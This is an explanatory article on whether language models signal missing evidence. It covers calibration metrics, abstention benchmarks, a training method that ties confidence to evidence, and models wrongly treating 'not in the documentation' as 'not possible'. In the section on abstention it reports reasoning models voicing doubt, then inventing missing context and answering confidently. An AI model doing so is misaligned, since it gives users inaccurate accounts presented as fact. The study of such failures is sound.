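# Do language models say when they lack evidence? Calibration, coding advice and the risk of confident discouragement

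## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, as *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) notes. Forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right, whether the answer is "this works" or "this cannot work". Calibration matters because the damage a mistake does depends partly on how sure the answer sounded. This applies to chat models, which answer people's questions about software, and to coding agents, which act on their own answers as they read files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

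A developer might ask a model whether a charting library can update a single data point without redrawing the whole chart, when the library's manual doesn't mention it. The model might answer with a flat "no", or it might reply that the manual doesn't cover this. It might also put the chance at 70%, because the library keeps its data in an ordinary array, and suggest a ten-line script that changes one value and shows what happens.

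The flat "no" is a discouraging verdict, a statement that an approach will not work or is not worth trying. It gives no probability, but most readers will take it as close to certain, and it is wrong if the library does support the update. "The manual does not say" stays true whatever the library can do, because it is a claim about the manual, and the model that gives this reply abstains on the developer's actual question. The 70% estimate does address that question, and the developer knows which test would count for or against it. An estimate is not always the best reply, though. If the manual lists everything the library can do, "no" is a sound inference, and if the model has nothing to base an estimate on, 70% is an invented number.

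### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches that share. A model that fixes one bug in five, and gives each fix a 20% chance of working, is calibrated even though most of its fixes fail. A model that fixes nine in ten but claims certainty every time is much more accurate, but overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found a similar difference between two image-recognition networks. The average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network recognised more of the images, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

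Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence or the knowledge is insufficient. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes it from refusal on safety grounds, where a policy rules the answer out, and from a partial answer, where the model offers what it does have. A model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, then answering with confidence *p* earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. If a wrong answer loses just 1 point, the threshold drops to 50%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%.

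Two equally well-calibrated models can abstain at very different rates, and a high rate of "I don't know" doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured abstention and calibration separately. They gave fourteen models 3,000 questions that the models should mostly have been unable to answer, about invented people and places, events after the end of training, very obscure facts, and values blacked out of a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged on 86% of them, more than any other model. But when it answered without hedging, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on only 28%, and its average gap was 37 points, the second smallest of the fourteen. Across the group, the researchers found no clear link between abstention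 and calibration, though fourteen models are too few to rule one out. The percentages are also rough, because the rule-based program that sorted the replies missed a good deal of hedging that human coders recognised.

The same experiment showed why abstentions cannot go into a calibration score. The researchers asked for a confidence number after each reply and told the model to report 0 if it had not answered. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Two Claude models mostly reported values such as 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly express confidence in the decision to abstain. A calibration score needs a number and an outcome that concern the same claim. If a model tells the developer that the manual does not contain the answer and adds "95% sure", the 95% is about the manual, so running the script cannot confirm or refute it.

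### Four ways to obtain a confidence

For most purposes, research on this question in language models starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true and trained them to predict which questions they could answer. Researchers now use four sources of confidence, and each can give a different number for the same answer.

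One source of confidence scores is the model's own token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text, and assigns each possible next token a probability. For a line of code, Spiess and colleagues compute both the mean and the product of these probabilities. The product is the probability of that exact line, so it shrinks with every added token. The mean avoids this, but it still measures how expected the text was, and expected code can be broken. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, yet each string has its own probability. A neater variant, which goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True". All of these methods require access to the probabilities, and Gros and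 Devanbu (2025) note in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* that some closed models block it.

Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples requires only the model's text output. If the model is asked the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and eight of the answers agree, the confidence is 80%. This takes about ten times as much computing. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that the method scores the question, not any one chain of reasoning. It is also hard to apply to code. Lin and colleagues give the example of two database queries that look different but return the same result, which a comparison of the text would count as disagreement. Nor does agreement reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Ten flat "no"s about the charting library would give 100% confidence, even if all ten rested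 on the same gap in the manual.

The name of this method, "sampling-based consistency", can mislead. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) uses it for the share of twenty generated programs that pass the tests. This is a success rate, which nobody can know before running the tests.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its answer, as a number or in words such as "probably". It takes almost no extra computation, works with any model, and is the only one of the four that a developer usually sees. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, ask whether, when a model writes "80%", we should trust the 80% or the probability the model gave to writing it. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids the choice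 by averaging over all ten digits that could follow "0.", weighted by their probabilities. Lin and colleagues add that the stated figure changes with the wording of the request and tends to be high and round, largely because of training.

The last source is a classifier that reads the model's internal states. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers for many answers already marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict the mark from them. A trained probe takes little enough computation to run at every step of an agent's work. However, the method requires marked answers and access to the model's internal states, and a probe may not work well on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions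 can judge an agent's actions in a long task.

### Measuring the match

Once every answer has a confidence and an outcome, four metrics summarise how well the two fit. Write *c* for the confidence in an answer, and *y* for the outcome: 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and there may be a single answer at 0.8137. The usual way round the problem is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins according to how many of the *N* answers each one holds:

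$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, computed without bins. Lower scores are better. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

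$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_i = c_j)$$

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures mean overconfidence in coding agents, which is their average confidence minus their success rate. It is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

$$\text{Mean overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)$$

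Suppose a model writes twenty patches, each a small change to a program meant to fix a bug. It gives ten of them a 90% chance of passing the tests, and six pass. It gives the other ten a 60% chance, and five pass.

- **ECE.** The gap is 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 60%. Each bin holds half the patches, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.
- **Brier score.** At 90%, a patch that passes adds 0.01 and one that fails adds 0.81. At 60% the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36 = 5.9, and 5.9 / 20 = 0.295.
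- **AUROC.** Eleven patches pass and nine fail, which makes 99 pairs. The passing patch has the higher confidence in 30 pairs, the failing patch in 20, and 49 are ties. That gives (30 + 24.5) / 99, or about 0.55.
- **Mean overconfidence.** Average confidence is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.55, so the difference is 0.20.

ECE and mean overconfidence match here because the model is overconfident in both bins. They can differ when it is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another. If seven of the ten patches at 90% confidence passed, and five of ten others at 30%, the errors would be +0.2 and −0.2, so mean overconfidence would be zero but ECE would still be 0.20. Putting all twenty patches in one bin would bring ECE to zero as well. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

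Two confidence signals can also have similar AUROC but different ECE. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the verbalized confidence of the same forecasting model had almost identical AUROC, about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and that of the verbalized confidence was 0.093. The verbalized confidence had the higher ECE because its high values were too high. For example, forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. Both signals were equally good at separating likelier forecasts from less likely ones, but only the probe's numbers roughly matched how often the forecasts came true.

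### Why one wrong answer proves little

All these metrics are averages over many answers, and calibration has no meaning for a single one. A calibrated model should be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Spiess and colleagues begin with a buggy line of code to which GPT-3.5 gave an average token probability of 91%. That one error is compatible with perfect calibration. But they also found that the model's success rate over thousands of completions was far below its confidence, which is evidence of poor calibration.

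The number of answers needed to detect miscalibration depends on the size of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the 90% in the patch example were accurate and the outcomes independent, six or fewer of the ten patches would pass about 1.3% of the time, so four failures are fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. At a true rate of 60%, five or fewer would pass about 37% of the time, so the result in the 60% bin is almost no evidence of miscalibration. Chance also inflates ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% on ten patches will show an average gap of about 0.07 by chance, so a small ECE from a small test is weak evidence of miscalibration.

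Calibration is measured the same way when a model rules out an approach. If the approach later works, the model has given one wrong answer, which isn't enough to show that it is overconfident. To show that, someone would have to collect many such verdicts, with the model's confidence in each, and find out how often the approaches worked. This means trying approaches the model advised against, which takes more work than running a test suite on finished patches.

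### Calibrated and useless

A model can also be perfectly calibrated without helping a developer decide which patches to review. The success rate across the twenty patches was 55%, so a model that assigned 55% to every patch would have an ECE and a mean overconfidence of zero, but its estimates would not distinguish one patch from another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of rain forecasts. A forecast that repeats the long-run average every day is calibrated, but a more refined one lets people fit their plans to the weather. Gros and Devanbu call the pattern of repeating one probability "bucket collapse" and warn that it can make ECE misleadingly low.

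The table compares the model from the example with three others. All four face twenty patches of which eleven pass.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten (six pass), 60% on ten (five pass) | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 60% and 50% on the same two groups | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 55% on every patch | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% on ten (nine pass), 20% on ten (two pass) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 | 0 |

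Three of the four have a perfect ECE, and only the model in the bottom row is much help. The Brier score picks it out because it rewards calibration and separation together. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{outcome variance} - \text{sharpness} + \text{lack of calibration}$$

The outcome variance depends only on the overall success rate and is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 here. Sharpness measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall rate. For the original model, the sum is 0.2475 − 0.0025 + 0.05 = 0.295. Correcting the model's numbers to 60% and 50% removes the 0.05 but leaves the sharpness at 0.0025, because the two groups of patches had similar success rates.

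Because outcome variance differs between tests, Spiess and colleagues also report a skill score, the proportion by which a model improves on the constant forecast. The original model's skill score is (0.2475 − 0.295) / 0.2475, or about −0.19, so by this measure it does worse than always forecasting 55%.

Li and colleagues find a version of the same weakness within a single question. Suppose the model would be right about the charting library 20% of the time from the manual alone, and 80% of the time after reading the source code. If it states 50% confidence in both situations, and they come up equally often, it is calibrated on average, but the developer can't tell from its confidence that the manual was insufficient. They therefore add a second requirement, that when the evidence changes, the model's confidence should change by as much as its chance of being right. They define evidence as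 sufficient if it lets the model answer correctly when combined with its existing knowledge, so the same manual can be sufficient for one model but not for another.

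## Do models say so when they lack the evidence to answer?

When answering from memory, some leading models now say they don't know most of the time when they lack the answer. Others with equally good overall scores still guess about half the time. Models are less reliable at noticing when information is missing from a document or a patient's record, though most of the evidence for this comes from older or smaller models.

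### Answers from memory

The developer with the charting library might ask a question without supplying the manual, leaving the model with only what it learned in training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models in this situation with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including software engineering. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong answer subtracts the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

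The test also measures how often a model hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false answer as fact. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not right, including refusals and partial answers. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so a model can have a high rate and still be wrong on few questions overall.

In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had net scores of 42 and 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, and Argon answered 50%. Their hallucination rates, meaning the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 51% for Astra and 15% for Argon. Out of every 100 questions, Astra therefore got about 19 wrong and left about 18 without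 a full answer, while Argon got about 8 wrong and left about 42. Someone who can easily check each answer may prefer Astra because it answers more questions correctly. But if each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, the same replies would give Argon about 26 and Astra about 6.

Neither rate proves that a model is overconfident. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% confident. A well-calibrated model that answered whenever it was 55% sure would therefore give many wrong answers, each raising its hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues describe their test as a measure of "knowledge calibration", but the two scores measure accuracy and abstention, since neither compares a model's stated confidence with whether the answer was correct.

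Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The highest net score is 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it gives wrong answers to about 12% of the questions and no correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The lowest rate is 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's 15% came from the older set of questions, so the difference between its two rates doesn't show how much the model itself changed.

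LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the next lowest rate, 8%. A model can avoid false answers while answering few questions correctly, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

These are large changes for a single year. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test first appeared in November 2025. Anthropic led then because its models had low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly through accuracy. Now Anthropic's best model has the highest accuracy and Google's models have the lowest hallucination rates. Models therefore differ a good deal in how readily they admit ignorance, and an impression formed on last year's version may be out of date.

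People mostly ask chatbots easier questions than these. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Their checks included whether an answer expressed uncertainty and acknowledged that its information might be out of date. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes chatbots that presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

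Abstention would be a poor remedy for these errors, because the model has an answer that was once right or is right in Scotland. Readers need a date or a caveat, because without one they can't tell from the reply whether a figure is current. Full Fact also found a handful of clear cases where answers were inconsistent over time, so one correct reply is weak evidence that the next person to ask will also get a correct one. However, twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often deployed chatbots make confident errors.

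The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers generated from the UK government's website. It measured the factuality and length of the answers and how often the models declined to answer, and concluded that the high variance in their answers undermines trust. In many cases smaller models did about as well as large closed ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

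### Questions with a piece missing

Some questions leave out a fact that no amount of general knowledge could supply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give their dog, which has a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram. A good reply would ask for the dog's weight, because the dose depends on it.

To test for such replies, the researchers reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests. For these three, they chose problems that give background before the final question, and paired each original with a copy containing only that question. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack context, while others rest on false premises, are unclear, are matters of opinion, can't be answered by anyone, or concern events after the model's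 training. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't succeed by always abstaining.

The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added caveats or pointed out what could not be answered, even if it answered another part of the question. This is broader than Ravikumar's definition, which treats partial answers separately. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

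The main measure, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly all on one set of "known unknowns" to almost none on a set of clinical questions. Within the Llama family, a model with 405 billion parameters abstained hardly more often than one with 8 billion. More accurate models did not reliably abstain more either, and on questions whose answers had changed since training, they tended to abstain less.

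Models trained to reason at length were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. In some cases the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning, but then invented the missing context and gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy and generally lowered abstention further. The way developers reward models during training partly explains these results.

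These results come from an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and the comparison of reasoning with ordinary models covers two open models. Gemini 4 Argon had its low hallucination rates at its highest reasoning setting, so a model can reason at length and still abstain often. But declining to answer a question about an obscure fact is a different skill from noticing that a problem is missing a number, and a model could have improved at only one of them.

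In a newer study, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models) on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The first experiment added warnings to the questions. These ranged from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might not allow a certain diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if unsure. The warnings barely affected accuracy. GPT-5 answered between 82% and 84% of the questions correctly under every wording. Its confidence was slightly lower than that, and it was the only model whose confidence was close to its accuracy.

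The researchers interpret this as a sign that confidence is insensitive to lost information, but the warnings removed no information. Every patient detail and the right option were still there, so a model that could answer the question without them had little reason to become less confident. The abstract also says that accuracy fell as uncertainty grew, but accuracy stayed roughly level in the first experiment.

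In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Models differed considerably in how often they chose it, and some still chose other options with high confidence. That was a failure, since all the other options were wrong. But the patient's details were again complete, so a doctor might well say that the right diagnosis was missing from the list, not that the information was insufficient. The task is more like a developer asking which of three functions updates a single data point when none of them does. It tests whether a model can reject all the options, but not whether it would notice that a blood test was missing.

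### Confidence that follows the evidence

Li and colleagues removed the blood tests. Their method, SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), trains a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely it is to answer correctly from the information it is given.

The researchers use the term "evidence state" for a question together with some of the available evidence. For a medical case, the model always sees the patient's history, and different states add different combinations of the physical examination, imaging and other tests. The researchers also used questions that require three facts from three Wikipedia paragraphs, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a certain film's director. These states contain none, one, two or all three of the paragraphs. Irrelevant paragraphs replace the missing ones, so that the model can't use length to judge how much evidence it has, except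 in the state that contains only the question.

Next, a fixed copy of the model answers each state ten times. The share of right answers is the state's success rate. If seven of the ten are right, the target for the model's confidence is 70%.

The model then sees the same state with a different request. It must choose between A, to answer now because the information is sufficient, and S, to seek more. It never writes out a reply. The method takes the scores the model gives to the two letters, ℓ<sub>A</sub> and ℓ<sub>S</sub>, and turns them into a confidence:

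$$c(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_S}}$$

Finally, training adjusts the model so that *c*(*x*) approaches the success rate. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true success probability, *p*\*(*x*), but the errors average out over many states. The correct answers are needed only during training, after which the model has to judge from the question and the evidence alone.

Besides being calibrated across evidence states, the confidence should move with the evidence. For any two states *s* and *t* of the same question:

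$$c(x_t) - c(x_s) \approx p^*(x_t) - p^*(x_s)$$

Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared gap between confidence and success probability splits into two parts, one from the error in a question's average confidence and one from the error in how confidence changes between the question's states. The model that states 50% about the charting library, whether its chance of being right is 20% or 80%, has the correct average confidence, so the first part is zero. The second part is 0.3², or 0.09, and the model can reduce it only by adjusting its confidence to the evidence.

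Before this training, the models' confidence depended more on how much evidence they had than on whether it was the right evidence. Some questions required three paragraphs, with each answer leading to the next. When the model had only the first two, the equivalent of knowing the director and the birthplace but not the river, its confidence averaged 71%, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence with the same two paragraphs was 16%.

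One medical case shows a similar pattern. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has not passed stool since birth. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, and only a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| Evidence shown | Right answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
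|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History, examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History, X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |
| All four | 10 | 100% | 97% |

The untrained model was almost certain from the start. The trained model became highly confident only after it was given the biopsy result, though its 50% confidence based on the history alone was still far above its 20% success rate.

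Across four models and three datasets, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20–60% compared with the untrained A-or-S confidence and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. These Brier scores compare confidence with a success rate rather than a single outcome, so they tend to be lower than those in the patch example.

A standard correction called Platt scaling achieves much of the Brier gain without the new training. It stretches or shifts all of a model's confidences without changing their order. For the larger model, Kimi K2.6, on real hospital admissions, Platt scaling cut the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124, and SuffiCE reached 0.105. The AUROC results are stronger evidence for the new training, because SuffiCE raised AUROC to 0.844 while Platt scaling left it at 0.686. Confidence stated in words or numbers did no better than the untrained signal's AUROC of 0.686.

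How closely confidence follows the evidence depends on the task. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rate as evidence was added, where 1 is a perfect linear match. For Qwen3.8-27B on the Wikipedia questions, training raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.72. On the two medical datasets, the correlation after training was between 0.39 and 0.63, depending on the model, so even trained models' confidence follows the evidence only loosely there. High confidence also does not always mean a reliable answer. In the tenth of the Wikipedia questions with the highest SuffiCE confidence, 69% of answers were right, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest untrained confidence.

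Training had to include incomplete evidence. A model trained only on complete cases learned which questions were hard, but its confidence was worse on every measure when evidence was missing. It is unknown whether the method would help a coding agent, because none of the tasks involved code and the researchers prepared all the evidence in advance, so no model searched for its own.

### Why the same document can be enough for one model and not another

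Many tests label each question by whether the document supports an answer. Li and colleagues argue that the right label also depends on which model is reading the document. They credit *Sufficient Context* (2025), by Joren and colleagues, with a first step toward this view, the finding that models often answer correctly from insufficient context.

In their own figures, accuracy on US medical licensing questions varied widely between models. Given the same evidence states, Qwen3.5-4B was right 44% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 50%, Qwen3.8-27B 62% and Kimi K2.6 71%. A model with more medical knowledge can fill in more of what the record leaves out. On the hospital admissions, where the models only had to choose among four abdominal diseases, all of them were right between 81% and 83% of the time.

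Likewise, a model trained on the charting library's source code may correctly answer that a single data point can be updated, even though the manual never mentions it. A test that accepts only "the manual does not say" would penalize that correct answer. The test would be right to penalize a flat "no" based on the fact that the manual doesn't mention it.

Judging whether evidence is sufficient by how often the model answers correctly ignores why its answers are right. A model that guesses blindly among four diseases will be right a quarter of the time. A correct answer from memory can also mislead a developer who asked what the manual says, particularly if the model remembers another version of the library. For such a request, the model should say which part of its answer comes from the manual, which a single confidence number can't convey.

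One model may also be able to judge whether another has enough evidence to answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would answer correctly, without showing it Kimi's answers. By Brier score, its estimates were at least as good as those of Kimi trained on its own success rates. Smaller models predicted less well. Much of the ability to tell whether evidence is sufficient can therefore come from recognising what information a question requires, rather than from introspection.

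None of the three studies on missing information tested Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement on AA-Omniscience is indirect evidence that the strongest recent models also handle incomplete documents better than GPT-4o did.

### When the prompt produces the abstention

A high abstention rate can also result from the instructions a model is given. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more on unanswerable questions when they had a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They doubt that the prompt made the models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

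Suppose a model abstains on 30% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, and telling it to admit when it doesn't know raises those rates to 60% and 35%. A test containing only unanswerable questions would show abstention doubling. But the gap between the two rates is still 25 percentage points, and the model now withholds many answers it could have given. A developer who tells an assistant to say when the manual doesn't cover something can run into the same problem. If the assistant also says this about topics the manual does cover, the statement becomes less informative.

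The reply format also affects how a model can express uncertainty. In the first medical experiment, the models had to pick one of four diagnoses, so they could express uncertainty only by lowering their confidence. The second experiment offered "insufficient information" as a choice, which made abstaining possible but also suggested it. A model that picks this option may not mention missing information unprompted in an ordinary conversation.

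Giving a model the option to ask for more evidence doesn't ensure that it will. Li and colleagues' request named "seek more information" as one of two possible replies, but the untrained Qwen3.5-9B still gave the other reply a 96% probability when it had only the baby's history. The trained model's confidence rose from 51% without the biopsy result to 97% with it. The wording can't account for this rise, because the request was the same in both cases.

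## Do models treat "not in the documentation" as "not possible"?

Small models often treat "not in the documentation" as "not possible". When a document covers only part of a subject, and the only clue to this is the kind of document it is, they usually answer "no" where the right answer is "unknown". Larger models have made a similar mistake with their training data, rejecting true facts that were newer than the data. There is little evidence about software documentation, and most of it is individual reports of false denials. Researchers have good counts of the opposite error, in which a model invents something that doesn't exist.

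### When a missing entry justifies a "no"

Database theory has two ways to treat a statement that is missing from a database. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised in 1978, a statement counts as false if it is neither in the database nor derivable from it. This suits an airline's booking system, because the airline isn't selling any flight that is missing from it. Under the open-world assumption, the same statement counts as unknown. This suits a phone's contact list, because a person missing from it may still exist. Many real sources need the local closed-world assumption, which treats some kinds of entry as complete and leaves the rest open.

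Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set two conditions for a "no". The source must be complete for the subject it covers, and that subject must include everything the question asks about. Write *S*(*q*) for the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) for the scope of the evidence *E*. If the evidence doesn't mention the item, then:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete for } S(E) \text{ and } S(q) \subseteq S(E) \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

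Suppose the developer asks whether the charting library has an option for updating a single data point, and the source contains no such option.

| Source | What it covers | What the missing entry supports |
|---|---|---|
| Full reference of every public option | The whole library | "No, this version has no such option" |
| Reference for the axes module | Every option in one module | "Not in the axes module", but unknown for the library |
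| Tutorial | A selection of common tasks | Unknown |

Even the full reference shows only that the library has no ready-made option, not that the task is impossible. A short script that changes one value in the data array might still work, and a list of options wouldn't include it.

An incomplete source can still change the odds. Let *p* be the probability that the option exists before the developer looks, and *m* the probability that the source would mention it if it did. After finding nothing, the probability is:

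$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

A model might start with a 70% estimate that an option exists. If the tutorial would mention such an option 30% of the time, its absence there lowers the estimate to 62%. If the full reference would mention it 98% of the time, its absence there lowers the estimate from 70% to about 4%. The axes reference wouldn't list such an option even if it existed, so its absence there leaves the estimate at 70%. A calibrated model would be nearly certain that the option doesn't exist only after reading the full reference.

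### How often small models say "no" too soon

Min and colleagues built a test of this judgement, called CROWN-QA, in which every question concerns something that the evidence doesn't mention. Its core is 2,500 matched pairs of items that share the same question and facts and differ only in what the source covers. In one pair, the question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and the evidence lists three titles without that phrase. The answer is "no" when the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" when they come from the "highlights digest".

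Half of the pairs contrast a complete source with a partial one, as here. The other half contrast a complete source with one that is complete only for a narrower scope, such as the main track of a conference when the question is about all tracks. The pairs cover student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal and policy rules, and catalogues.

A model can make two errors. Over-closure means answering "no" because something isn't mentioned, although the source doesn't cover everything asked about. Under-closure means answering "unknown" although a complete source justifies a "no". A model that always answers "no" has 100% over-closure and no under-closure, and one that always answers "unknown" has the reverse.

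The researchers tested Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Each cell in the table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rules | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
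| Rules and "unknown" if in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rules and a second look | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |
| Structured answer | 20 / 14 | 13 / 11 | 56 / 2 |
| Structured answer and reasoning | 25 / 4 | 18 / 7 | 40 / 2 |

With the plain prompt, the models got both members of a pair right only 23–48% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the wording, because the plain prompt asks the model to choose between "certified negative" and "unknown" without defining either label. But even when the prompt included rules for when each label applies, over-closure was still between 13% and 45%.

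Adding step-by-step reasoning to the rules gave Haiku and Gemma their largest gains in overall accuracy. Telling the models to answer "unknown" if in doubt was less useful, and only Gemma, which answered "no" far too often, clearly benefited. The instruction halved Qwen's over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure, and it barely changed Haiku's results.

Whether a source's coverage was stated or implied mattered more than most of the prompts. With rules and reasoning, the models got both members right in 95–100% of the complete-versus-partial pairs when the coverage was stated, but in only 6–15% when it had to be inferred from the kind of source. Under the four main prompts (plain, rules, rules with reasoning, and structured answer), they correctly answered "unknown" for at most 28% of the implicitly partial sources. Asking for "unknown" in doubtful cases raised Haiku's rate to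 40%. A second look raised Qwen's to 58%, but Qwen then accepted only 54% of the implicitly complete sources as complete.

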